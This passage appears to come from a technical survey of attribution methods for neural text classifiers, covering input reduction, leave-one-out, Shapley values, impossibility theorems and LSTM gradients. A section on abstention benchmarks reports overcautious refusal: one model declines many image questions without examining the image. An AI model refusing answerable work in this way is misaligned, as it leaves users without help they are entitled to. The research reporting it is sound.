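With three labels, entropy is highest, at 1.10, when each has a probability of one third. It is only 0.13 when one label has 0.977 and the other two share the rest equally. They ran input reduction on every training example, collected the shortest versions into a set $\tilde{\mathcal{X}}$, and trained the network to maximise

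$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x} \in \tilde{\mathcal{X}}} H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

The first sum rewards correct labels on ordinary examples, and the second rewards doubt on reduced ones. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance, and they used 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA. Training alternated between two batches of ordinary examples and two of reduced ones. Afterwards they ran input reduction again on the validation sets:

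| Task | Words left before | Words left after | Change in accuracy on full inputs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 4.97 | +0.62 |
| SNLI | 1.50 | 2.20 | +0.01 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 2.87 | −0.07 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so the networks did not need to be confident on fragments to do well on ordinary inputs. The reduced inputs got longer because input reduction stops when the label changes, and a small change can put another label ahead if a network's probabilities for a fragment are nearly even.

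The Tesla question was now reduced only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52 instead of 0.91. The reduced question "Who the defeat the" became "Who Broncos defeat AFC Championship game", which a reader could answer from the passage. The SNLI hypothesis about dancing was reduced to "two man dancing", which does conflict with a premise about a man and a woman. But BiMPM's confidence on that fragment was 0.717, about the same as it had been on "dancing".

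Longer fragments are what one would expect after training against short ones, so the tests with people are more informative. Feng and colleagues repeated both of them. The table gives the new results, with the change in points since the first round:

| Task | Human accuracy | Change | Preferred to random | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 51.61 | +19.89 | 62.75% | +9.05 |
| SNLI, entailment | 32.37% | +4.71 | 50.62% | +8.31 |
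| SNLI, neutral | 50.50% | −2.16 | 58.94% | +8.30 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 63.90% | +3.30 | 56.92% | +7.05 |
| VQA | 51.85% | +11.25 | 61.88% | +0.28 |

Some of the large improvement on SQuAD, from 31.72 to 51.61, must come from length alone, since readers usually learn more from five words than from two. But the choice of words seems to have improved too, because in the preference test people chose the new reduced fragments over random ones of the same length more often than before.

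The results are much weaker on SNLI. Feng and colleagues write that human accuracy rose on all three tasks, but on SNLI this is true only of the average over the labels, which rose from about 47% to 49%. With samples of this size, that increase could easily be chance. Accuracy fell slightly on neutral pairs and was still no better than guessing on entailment. SNLI is also the dataset with the best-documented artifacts. If a word in the hypothesis predicts the label, training the network to be slightly less confident may not stop it from using that word.

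Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on inputs shortened at random to the same lengths. They report, without figures, that this neither improved accuracy nor made the reduced inputs longer. This suggests that the networks in the main experiment had not just learned to be less confident on short inputs, because random fragments could have taught them that equally well. Input reduction finds the fragments on which a network is most confident, and these probably give training more overconfidence to correct.

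The entropy objective has a drawback: it treats every reduced input as meaningless. If a film review is reduced to "terrible", an even split between "positive" and "negative" would be the wrong output. The paired tasks mostly avoid this problem, but applying the method to sentiment would require a way to exclude reduced inputs that still justify their label.

### Does a fragment explain the original prediction?

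The main objection to input reduction is that nothing in SQuAD resembles the question "did". DrQA's answer to it may therefore depend on arbitrary details of its weights that don't affect its answers to real questions. In that case the reduction would show how DrQA handles strange inputs, not why it gave its answer to the Tesla question.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) examine this objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. The usual version, which they take from Hooker and colleagues, is that nobody can tell whether a network does worse on a shortened input because it lost information or because the input is unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues don't accept this for a single trained network, because the change in the words caused the change in the prediction, and a network to which the shortened input was familiar would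 be a different network.

They argue that someone who reads that a word was important assumes the network learned from data to treat it as evidence. But on unfamiliar inputs, the output also depends on factors such as the network's random initial weights. Their example is a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word leaves just the mask token, which never occurred in this sentiment training, so every importance score depends on an output that the network had no chance to learn.

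Which words survive input reduction depends partly on chance. When Longpre and colleagues changed only the random seed between two copies of a network, the surviving words overlapped by just 57.1%, although some of that variation may reflect real differences in what the copies learned.

Hase and colleagues propose adding a shortened copy of each training example to the training data, with the same label and a random 5% to 50% of the words. On six datasets, BERT models trained this way lost an average of 0.7 points of accuracy on full texts but gained up to 22.9 points on randomly shortened ones.

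They then searched for small sets of words that preserve the model's confidence, and averaged the loss of confidence over sets of 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the text. On SNLI, with the best search, ordinary BERT models were on average 1.65 points more confident on the selected words than on the full text, while models trained on shortened texts were 14.16 points less confident. So at least on SNLI, much of the confidence in fragments came from a lack of training on fragments. On four datasets with longer documents, where the search never removed the question or claim, the two kinds of model differed by less than 2.5 points.

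Feng and colleagues largely share this diagnosis. They also hold that networks are confident about fragments because they were never trained otherwise, but their remedy is very different. They train the network to give all labels equal probability, whatever the fragment. Hase and colleagues keep the original label, which teaches the network how often each label goes with the remaining words. "Terrible" would then rightly keep a high probability of "negative", but "nobody" would also keep a high probability of contradiction, because that is the likely label for it in SNLI. Training on shortened texts can therefore make confidence more realistic without removing the artifacts.

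One reply to the objection is that people do send incomplete text to classifiers, and Feng and colleagues describe their result as evidence that incomplete user input can produce unreasonable confidence. A system that confidently answers a question too incomplete to understand has a fault, whether or not this explains its other answers. But they found "did" by searching for words to delete, and a hurried user would be more likely to type "Tesla Astor money". Measuring how much the fault matters in practice would require fragments that users actually wrote.

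The other reply is that leave-one-out and occlusion also rely on altered inputs. To score "Broncos", leave-one-out runs DrQA on "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl?", the same question that the first step of the reduction produces. Anyone who rejects that input as evidence has to reject the leave-one-out heatmap too.

How much this matters depends on the number of missing words. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, tested whether more natural inputs lead to better attributions for BERT classifiers. Instead of deleting a word, they replaced it with BERT's most likely predictions for that position and averaged the results. They found no evidence that this was better than simply deleting the word (leave-one-out). One reason is that deleting a single word hardly reduces a classifier's accuracy. Another is that the replacement can be the original word. Before "air balloons",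 BERT nearly always predicts "hot", so "hot" gets a score near zero however much the classifier relies on it.

The result was different for LIME, which removes about half the words at a time. Filling those gaps with words predicted by BERT consistently improved LIME's scores in tests that deleted the top-ranked words and retrained the classifier, but the heatmaps did not match human annotations any better.

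Pham and colleagues also found that tests of attribution methods tend to give the best scores to whichever method alters the text in the same way as the test. Plain leave-one-out scored best when the test deleted words, and the replacement method scored best when the test replaced them. So a test built on the same natural-looking inputs as an attribution method is not enough to show that those inputs work.

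On this evidence, the early steps of a reduction are much more informative about the original prediction than the last steps. Without "Broncos", the question is still close to a normal one, so DrQA's unchanged confidence is fair evidence that it didn't depend much on the name. The Tesla question becomes "Did" only after several deletions. DrQA's confidence on "Did" shows that it can be very confident with almost no question, but the objection is right that this doesn't reveal what DrQA used when it had all the words.

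### Missing information in newer models

A language model can write "I don't know", whereas the LSTM classifier has no output for doubt. Recent experiments suggest that having this option helps only some of the time.

Decision models are the closest current relatives of the old classifiers. They are built on language models but return a probability for each option in a list. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested such models on lists with every correct option removed. When the models had no way to decline, their mean confidence in the option they chose was between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the model and dataset. When the lists included "none of the above", the models chose it 93% to 100% of the time if the other options were random. On cases from the European Court of Human Rights, where the wrong options were plausible, they chose it only 7% to 37% of the time.

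Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, found similar results with American court opinions. The task was to pick the legal holding for which a court had cited a case. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and offered an option stating that none applied. Six ordinary language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of these items, and four decision models did so in 30% to 61%. The most cautious model, Jev, also declined 26% of the items that did contain the correct holding.

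A model can fail to decline a question even when its probabilities indicate that it is likely to be wrong. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) found that Jev's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones very well on real tasks, with a ranking score of 0.94 out of 1. Yet when Jev could pass a question to a stronger model, it did so for only 1.6% of the items and for 3 of its 40 errors. A confidence threshold set by the user would have caught more errors.

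These experiments remove the right answer from the options, which is not equivalent to removing part of the question, as input reduction does. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) replaced the correct option in 500 medical questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted any other choice as a failure to recognise missing evidence. But the questions still contained all their information, so a model that knew the answer might reasonably consider the replacement option false.

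*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to input reduction. Its 20 datasets include mathematics and science problems with everything before the final question deleted. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at declining to answer these questions. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often on average than the models they were based on, and often made up the missing details. They sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have some internal representation of whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2025 or earlier, so the 24% figure may not hold for current ones.

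*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) ran a more recent test on entailment, deleting the nouns from the sentences. Muse Glimmer 30B then gave the same answer to 96% to 99% of the items on three datasets, and Qwen3.8-27B gave the same answer to 90% on one of them. With the full sentences, the most common answer accounted for 51% to 64%. The models seem to have fallen back on a default answer, much as DrQA picks the same stretch of a passage when the question is empty. Shifting the scores to remove the default answer's advantage recovered up to 10 points of the lost accuracy. Temperature scaling couldn't have done this, because it never changes which answer scores highest.

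Asking a model to state its confidence in words may not help either. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) removed words from questions in order of importance, and the average confidence reported by two older models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, rose and fell without a consistent pattern.

Some newer models reliably decline to answer in at least one setting. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a set of questions about satellite images, models could always answer "insufficient evidence". Ten models gave that answer in at least 30 of the 36 runs where it was correct. Some were too cautious elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra declined to answer in 38.8% of the runs that asked it to recognise something in an image, usually without looking at any image. It declined 25 of these questions on all three attempts, and Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time.

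Developers can train models directly to make fewer confident errors. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that training on accuracy alone rewards guessing, and describes further training in which the model learns to answer only the factual questions it can get right. Confident errors became rarer, while accuracy on the questions it could already get right stayed about the same. The report also warns that too much of this training makes a model safe but unhelpful.

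Li and colleagues train a model's confidence to match the share of its answers that are correct, a more precise target than answering or declining. They show the model the same question with different pieces of evidence and sample several answers each time to measure that share. They also explain why calibration isn't enough. If a model answers correctly 90% of the time with all the evidence, 50% with half of it and 10% with none, a constant confidence of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated on average but wouldn't change with the evidence. On questions that require combining three facts, their training reduced the squared error of Qwen3.8-27B's confidence from 0.182 to 0.092 and raised its ranking score from 0.738 to 0.830.

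This target suits fragments better than the even split of Feng and colleagues, because it allows high confidence when a few words are enough. But it treats evidence as sufficient if the model answers correctly. The fragment "did" therefore counts as sufficient because DrQA answers the Tesla question correctly from it, even though the same word could have come from a question with a different answer. To catch this, a test would have to include questions about the same passage that have different answers but shrink to the same words.

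## Why a heatmap of the full sentence misses the behaviour

A leave-one-out heatmap depends only on the network's output for the full text and its outputs with one word removed. The network's behaviour with several words removed, as when DrQA answered from "did" alone, doesn't affect the heatmap.

### Two words that can replace each other

Suppose a sentiment network reads "a wonderful and delightful film". Let $a$ be 1 if "wonderful" is present and 0 if it isn't, and let $b$ be the same for "delightful". The score for "positive" minus the score for "negative" is

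$$z = -3 + 6 \cdot \max(a, b)$$

and the other words have no effect. The confidence in "positive" is then 0.953 with either word or both, and 0.047 with neither.

Deleting "wonderful" leaves "delightful" in place, so the confidence stays at 0.953 and "wonderful" scores 0. "Delightful" scores 0 for the same reason. The heatmap is blank, although the prediction depends entirely on these two words. If we delete "wonderful" and compute the heatmap again, "delightful" scores 0.905.

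The jump occurs because the two words do not each add a fixed amount to the confidence. The interaction term measures the departure from simple addition:

$$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0) = -0.905$$

It is negative because the two words together raise the confidence by less than the sum of what each would add alone. Grouping the terms differently gives

$$I = \big[f(1,1) - f(0,1)\big] - \big[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big] = 0 - 0.905$$

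The first bracket is the leave-one-out score of "wonderful" with "delightful" present, and the second is its score with "delightful" removed. The interaction is therefore how much the presence of one word changes the other's score.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle redundancy by averaging how much each word raises the output when the words are added to an empty text in every possible order. Whichever cue comes first raises the confidence by 0.905, and the other then adds nothing, so each gets an average of about 0.45. The two values sum to 0.905, the full difference between having both words and having neither.

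Shapley values identify the two words but don't show how they combine. The table compares this network with one where the two words' effects add, $z = -3 + 3a + 3b$, and one that requires both words, $z = -3 + 6 \cdot \min(a, b)$.

| How the words combine | Confidence with neither | With one | With both | Leave-one-out, each word | Interaction | Shapley value, each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
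| Either is enough | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0 | −0.905 | 0.453 |
| They add up | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.953 | 0.453 | 0 | 0.453 |
| Both are needed | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.453 |

All three networks have the same Shapley values, even though deleting one of the two words doesn't change the prediction in the network where either word is enough, and reverses it in the network where both are needed. Leave-one-out distinguishes the three networks, but where either word is enough, it gives each of them the same score as a word the network ignores.

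Testing every pair of words would catch this case, which means 190 tests for a twenty-word text. But if the review also contained "superb", and any one of the three words were enough, deleting any two of them would still change nothing. Catching that would require testing all 1,140 triples.

The masking search of Carter and colleagues does better here. They show that when the output is the maximum of several functions, each of which depends on its own words and reaches the threshold, the search returns each function's words separately. With a threshold of 0.9, it would return "wonderful" and "delightful" as two subsets if either is enough to reach it, and as one subset if both are needed.

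Real reviews often contain this kind of redundancy. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) masked the words of a text in order of importance until the predicted label changed. They tested only transformers. For BERT on IMDB film reviews, they had to mask 58% of the text on average with a random ranking and 10% with the best ranking, which came from a method that estimates Shapley values. Even 10% is 27 words in a 270-word review. A leave-one-out heatmap of such a review would probably be pale all over, because no single word decides the label.

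### The word that went from most to least important

Feng and colleagues observed one question's heatmap change completely after a single deletion. The passage describes a QuickBooks contest in which Death Wish Coffee won a free commercial, and the question was "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" The procedure first deleted "contest". In the remaining question, leave-one-out ranked "advertisement" as the most important word and "QuickBooks" as the least. After "QuickBooks" was deleted, "advertisement" became the least important word, and the procedure deleted it next. DrQA gave the same answer throughout.

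Deleting "QuickBooks" hardly affected the answer but greatly changed the scores of the other words, an effect Feng and colleagues call second-order sensitivity. They contrast it with earlier work on images by Ghorbani and colleagues, who had to search for changes that would alter a heatmap without altering the prediction. Here, deleting the least important word was enough.

The shift is the opposite of the one in the two-word example, where a word became more important after its substitute was removed. Here, "QuickBooks" likely counted against the answer unless "advertisement" was also present. If DrQA had simply needed both words, "QuickBooks" would have scored high too. With invented numbers, the confidence might be 0.95 with both words, 0.95 with only "advertisement", 0.50 with only "QuickBooks" and 0.95 with neither. "Advertisement" then scores 0.45 at first and 0 once "QuickBooks" is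 removed. Perhaps the name drew DrQA towards a different phrase in the passage when nothing in the question mentioned the prize. Feng and colleagues show the scores only as colours, so the real shift may have been smaller than in this example.

Feng and colleagues argue that a heatmap suggests a weighted sum of words, which is misleading for a network that combines words in other ways. They make an exception for the deep averaging network, which averages word embeddings. This exception is doubtful because the network passes the average through non-linear layers, so two words of praise can still be redundant.

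### High confidence shrinks the scores

Gradient scores have a separate problem when the network is very confident. With two labels, the gradient of the probability $p$ with respect to a word's embedding is

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\, \nabla z$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5, 0.045 at 0.953 and 0.001 at 0.999. A word with the same effect on $z$ therefore gets a score about 250 times smaller in a text classified with confidence 0.999 than in one classified with confidence 0.5.

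Within one text, the factor is the same for every word, so saturation shrinks all the scores without changing their order. This hides how much the words matter but not which matter most. The same holds for more than two labels, where $p(1-p)$ multiplies the gradient of the label's lead over a weighted average of its rivals. If a heatmap scales its colours to the highest score in each text, readers won't notice the shrinkage unless they compare the numbers across texts.

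The gradient can also badly underestimate the effect of deleting a word. Suppose a word contributes five points to $z$ and the confidence is 0.999. The gradient estimate of the drop is 5 × 0.001 = 0.005, but deleting the word would lower the confidence to 0.871, a drop of 0.128.

Scoring words by their effect on $z$ instead of $p$ removes the factor but doesn't correct for redundancy. In the two-word example, $z$ is 3 with either word alone or with both, so leave-one-out still gives each word 0. Redundancy also affects the ranking, because "wonderful" gets the same score as "a" and "film".

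### Is the network or the heatmap at fault?

Feng and colleagues blame the network for the low score of "Broncos". They add that leave-one-out exposes this fault, because a reader can see that the heatmap doesn't highlight the team's name. But leave-one-out on the full text can't reveal unreasonable behaviour that starts only after several unimportant words are removed.

Carter and colleagues, discussing their LSTM for beer reviews, similarly argue that a network may behave so oddly that an explanation which looks unreasonable is faithful. The two papers agree that an odd heatmap alone does not show that the attribution method is at fault.

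Researchers disagree about how to interpret the few words that remain after the others are removed. Feng and colleagues write that their reduced inputs resemble adversarial examples more than explanations of the original prediction, while Carter and colleagues treat their subsets as the reason for the decision. The two-word example supports a position between these. It is useful to know that "delightful" alone is enough for a positive prediction, but this doesn't show that the network relied on "delightful" rather than "wonderful" when it had both.

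Later papers interpret Feng's experiments differently. Zafar and colleagues cite them as evidence of faults in neural models that could make attributions unstable. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) cites them as showing that interpretation methods lack completeness, which would put the fault in the methods. But completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output from a baseline, and Feng and colleagues did not test this.

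To find where the fault lies, one has to check separately whether the score matches the effect of removing the word and whether the network's response makes sense for the task. For "Broncos", the score is accurate but the response makes no sense. In the saturated example, the gradient poorly predicts the effect of deleting a word, even if the network is behaving well. For "wonderful" and "delightful", the scores of 0 are accurate and the network's behaviour is sensible, since either word is a good reason to call a review positive, so the only mistake would be for a reader to conclude that neither word matters.

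### Attributions that change while predictions stay the same

Zafar and colleagues tested whether the same words are important to two networks that make the same predictions, using four pretrained transformers and four datasets. They trained each model twice, with different random starting weights in the layers above the pretrained part. For texts where both copies predicted the same label, they compared the top-scoring quarter of the words from each copy. As before, the overlap is the share of words in either set that appear in both.

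| Attribution method | Overlap between two trained copies | Overlap between a trained and an untrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 65% | 29% |

These figures are averages over the sixteen combinations of model and dataset. An overlap of 56% means that the two copies share about 72% of their top words, so the difference between them is smaller than it looks. Two random selections would overlap by about 14%.

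The comparison with untrained copies is more worrying, because a trained model's plain-gradient attributions overlapped as much with an untrained copy's as with another trained model's. But only the copy's top layers were untrained, and both models contained the same kind of pretrained network underneath, which may explain the high overlap. Only KernelSHAP clearly distinguished trained models from untrained ones.

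Sundararajan and colleagues proposed the principle that networks with equal outputs for every input should get identical attributions. Zafar and colleagues base their test on this principle and call their trained copies functionally equivalent, but the copies only shared most of their predicted labels. One copy could rely on "wonderful" and the other on "delightful", and they would agree on every review that contains both words. Different attributions would then be correct. Zafar and colleagues suggest redundancy in text as a possible cause of the differences, so the experiment is weak evidence against the attribution methods. It is better evidence that one model's heatmap may not hold for the model's next version.

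Ivankay and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the text. They tested two recurrent classifiers (an LSTM and an LSTM with an attention layer), a convolutional network and three transformers. Their algorithm first finds the words whose removal changes the attribution scores most. For each word, it tries up to fifteen near-synonyms with the same part of speech and picks the one that changes the scores most without changing the predicted label.

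In one film review, replacing "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage" left the confidence in "positive" at 0.99, but the correlation between the old and new integrated gradients scores was below 0.2. No type of network, recurrent or not, was significantly more stable than the others with either gradients or integrated gradients. Substitutions from a ready-made list, chosen without access to the model, also lowered the correlations for the LSTM.

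However, many of these substitutions changed the meaning, such as replacing "oil" with "tar" and "movie" with "cinematographic". Given a different and partly ungrammatical sentence, a network may actually reach the same label in a different way.

Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, address this by dividing the change in the attribution scores by the change in the text:

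$$k = \max_{\tilde{x}} \frac{d\big(A(\tilde{x}), A(x)\big)}{d_s(\tilde{x}, x)}$$

Here $A$ is the list of scores, $\tilde{x}$ is an edited text with the same predicted label, and $d_s$ measures how far the meaning has moved. A language model proposes replacements that fit the sentence. It changed "press the delete key" to "hit the delete key". Confidence in "negative" fell only from 0.99 to 0.95, but the correlation between the scores before and after the edit was −0.05. The older method produced "newspaper the delete key", with a correlation of 0.6. The ratio $k$ was 30 for the natural edit and 1.1 for the absurd one.

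This is a better test, since "hit" and "press" mean the same thing here. But the sentence has only four words and a full stop, so a change in one of the five scores can change the correlation a lot. The correlation also ignores the overall size of the scores, so reshuffling tiny scores affects it as much as reshuffling large ones.

Both papers assume that similar texts with the same prediction should have similar explanations. The two-word example is an exception, because deleting "wonderful" changes the heatmap but not the confidence, and both heatmaps are accurate. An unstable heatmap may therefore come from a bad method, or from a good method applied to a network with strong interactions.

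### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a user can learn from a feature's score about how the output responds when that feature changes. Their theorems apply to methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values. A complete method's scores sum to the model's output for the input minus its average output over a chosen baseline. When a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

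The theorems also have two premises about the setting:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest within that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it.

Under these conditions, for any choice of behaviour near the input and any score, there is a model that has both. For example, Sundararajan's one-variable function, which flattens out at 1, and the function $x/2$ both go from 0 at a baseline of 0 to 1 at $x = 2$, so both get a score of 1. Yet a small change in $x$ at that point changes $x/2$ and has no effect on the flat function. The flat function's plain gradient of 0 correctly describes the effect of that change, whereas its score of 1 does not.

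Bilodeau and colleagues then consider any rule that uses the score to decide between two behaviours, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "it falls". For each behaviour, the rule has a worst-case probability of being right, which is the lowest over all models with that behaviour. The two worst-case probabilities add up to at most 1, so by this measure no such rule beats a coin flip.

This is a worst-case result, so the score alone can't guarantee a correct answer, though the answer may still be right for most networks. The paper also includes an average-case result for a very simple class of models, $ax^n - x$ with a random $a$, where the sign of the score gave the wrong direction for the output at least a quarter of the time.

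Experiments with trained networks, none of which used text, also gave poor results. On five tabular and three image datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

The theorems fit LSTM text classifiers only loosely. Embeddings are continuous, as the first premise requires, but an LSTM is built from smooth functions, so it can only approximate a model whose behaviour changes abruptly. The practical problem probably remains, because two networks can behave almost identically at the word and at the baseline but differently in between. The theorems fit even less well when words are treated as present or absent, because Bilodeau and colleagues extend them only to discrete features with more than a few values. The three networks with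 identical Shapley values illustrate a similar loss of information, though they are not an instance of the theorem.

The result leaves several options open. It does not cover leave-one-out, which isn't complete: in the two-word example, its scores sum to 0 instead of 0.905. Nor does it cover linear models, for which most methods work. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient always detects whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change. And a user can always query the model directly. If its output can't change faster than a known rate $L$, then $n$ random queries detect a change of size $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$ with probability

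$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. For a change of 0.01 within a distance of 0.05, and a rate of 1, five queries give a probability of 92%. The number grows very quickly with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for ten features together. For a question about specific words, direct testing can be much cheaper. Four runs of the network would be enough to find out how "wonderful" and "delightful" combine.

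### Replies to the theorems

One response is to give up completeness. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual axioms restrict attribution methods too much. They prove that any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and the rule that irrelevant features score zero must equal gradient × input (measured from the baseline) plus a remainder. If the method also responds smoothly to changes in the model, the remainder is small whenever the model is nearly linear, so methods that obey these axioms can differ only slightly on such models.

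Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity, which here means that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. They start with very simple models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside, and build scores for other models from these. In one version, a feature's score is the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary.

With each other word present half the time, this version gives each cue in the table's networks a score of 0.953 where either cue is enough, 0.726 where they add up and 0.500 where both are needed. Unlike Shapley values, these scores distinguish the three networks. But an irrelevant word doesn't get zero, so the scores need careful reading. In the network where either cue is enough, "film" would score 0.726, the same as a cue in the network where they add up. The theorem doesn't apply to a method that drops completeness,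 but that doesn't prove that users can answer their questions with its scores.

Another option is to score groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents an impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and a positive result for group scores. A group score for "wonderful" and "delightful" would be 0.905, the drop in the classifier's output if both words were deleted. The method still has to find the right group. *Sum-of-Parts* also contrasts its simple functions with the complex ones that Bilodeau and colleagues assume. This is partly misleading, because their theorem needs a rich *class* of models, but the individual counterexamples are simple.

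Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different result, about retraining. They show that a ranking of features can't always be faithful to the model, stable when someone retrains it, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair without ties. Suppose two features are correlated, and one training run produces a model that relies more on the first while another run produces a model that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking without ties has to reverse the order of the two features between the models, so it can't be stable.

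This argument fits interchangeable words well and may help explain the differences that Zafar and colleagues found. But the evidence comes mainly from tabular data and concerns a feature's importance across a whole dataset, not in one text. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Their preprint also wrongly claims that Bilodeau and colleagues proved completeness and linearity can't coexist, but SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

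Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. If half the models relied only on "wonderful" and half only on "delightful", the average leave-one-out score would be about 0.45 for each word. This average fairly describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but it would be wrong for every individual model, because each would give one word 0.905 and the other 0. Someone who has to explain a decision by one particular model would still need to delete the words and rerun that model.

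## How recurrence distorts gradient and attention scores

Redundant words and saturated outputs can make a heatmap misleading for any network, but recurrence adds another problem. In a recurrent network, the first word of a review affects the output only through the states of all the later words, and its gradient passes back through the same states. If the gradient shrinks at each step, words far from the end get low scores. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) calls this vanishing saliency, where saliency means the size of the gradient.

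### From the chain rule to the forget gate

Write $S$ for the score of the predicted label. In a simple recurrent network, the embedding $x_t$ affects $S$ through $h_t$, which affects $h_{t+1}$, and so on up to the last state $h_T$. The chain rule multiplies the effects along this path:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_T}\;\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\;\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

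Each word after word $t$ adds one state-to-state factor in the middle. If the hidden state is a single number and the recurrent weight $V$ is 0.8, each factor is at most 0.8, because the slope of $\tanh$ never exceeds 1. The product of these factors over 50 later words is then at most about 0.000014.

An LSTM loses less because its memory passes from step to step without going through $\tanh$. The direct path from $c_{k-1}$ to $c_k$ has a slope of $f_k$, the forget gate. If we follow only that path, the effect of word $t$ on the last state is

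$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_t} \approx o_T \odot (1-\tanh^2 c_T) \odot \Big(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k\Big) \odot \frac{\partial c_t}{\partial x_t}$$

A forget gate of 0.9 leaves about 0.005 of the gradient after 50 steps, while a gate of 0.99 leaves 0.61.

The approximation omits the paths on which an earlier state changes the later gates. Ismail and colleagues argue that the gradient along these paths vanishes if the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrices is below 1, but a trained network may not meet this condition. Their simplified formula also applies the factor $o \odot (1-\tanh^2 c)$ at every step, although it should apply only once, at the end. If that factor were 0.64 and the forget gate 0.9, the formula would leave about a trillionth of the gradient after 50 steps, whereas the direct path would leave about 0.003 of it.

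### When a small gradient is accurate

A low score for an early word can be correct. The product of forget gates that shrinks the word's gradient also shrinks its contribution to the final memory. If the gates have removed 99.5% of what the word added to that memory, a heatmap should give the word a low score.

Trained classifiers do not always lose the effect of early words so quickly. The Yelp network with the line attractor kept most of the first word's effect on its running prediction until the end of a typical review.

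Recurrence distorts gradient scores when a network retains a word but barely responds to small changes in it. Suppose a network has a one-number state, $h_k = \tanh(3h_{k-1} + x_k)$, where $x_k$ is 1 for a positive word, −1 for a negative word and 0 for a neutral one. If ten neutral words follow the first word, the state settles at 0.995 when the first word is positive and at −0.995 when it is negative, so the first word determines the final state. But near either value the slope of $\tanh$ is only about 0.01, so each later step multiplies the gradient by about 0.03. After ten steps, the gradient with respect to the first word has shrunk by a factor of more than a hundred trillion.

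Occlusion gives the right answer in this case. Setting the first word to zero leaves the state at 0, so the output falls from 0.995 to 0.

### Signals in known places

Ismail and colleagues tested LSTMs on artificial sequences in which they knew where the evidence was. Each sequence had 100 steps with 100 numbers per step, all random noise. In one block, they added 1 to certain numbers for one class and subtracted 1 from them for the other. The block was early (roughly steps 0 to 30), in the middle (30 to 70) or late (70 to 100). They measured how well the gradient map overlapped with the input, on a scale from 0 to 1.

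| Network | Early: accuracy, overlap | Middle: accuracy, overlap | Late: accuracy, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4%, 0.000 | 98.6%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.019 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 50.7%, 0.000 | 53.2%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.013 |
| LSTM with max pooling | 99.9%, 0.002 | 100%, 0.001 | 100%, 0.002 |
| LSTM with self-attention | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.045 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100%, 0.103 | 100%, 0.124 | 100%, 0.110 |

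When the signal came early, the ordinary LSTM's accuracy was close to chance. It had not learned to use the signal, so a map that does not highlight the signal may well be faithful, and this case is not evidence against gradient scores.

When the signal was in the middle, the LSTM was right 98.6% of the time. Only the block carried information about the class, so the LSTM must have used it, yet the overlap was still 0.000.

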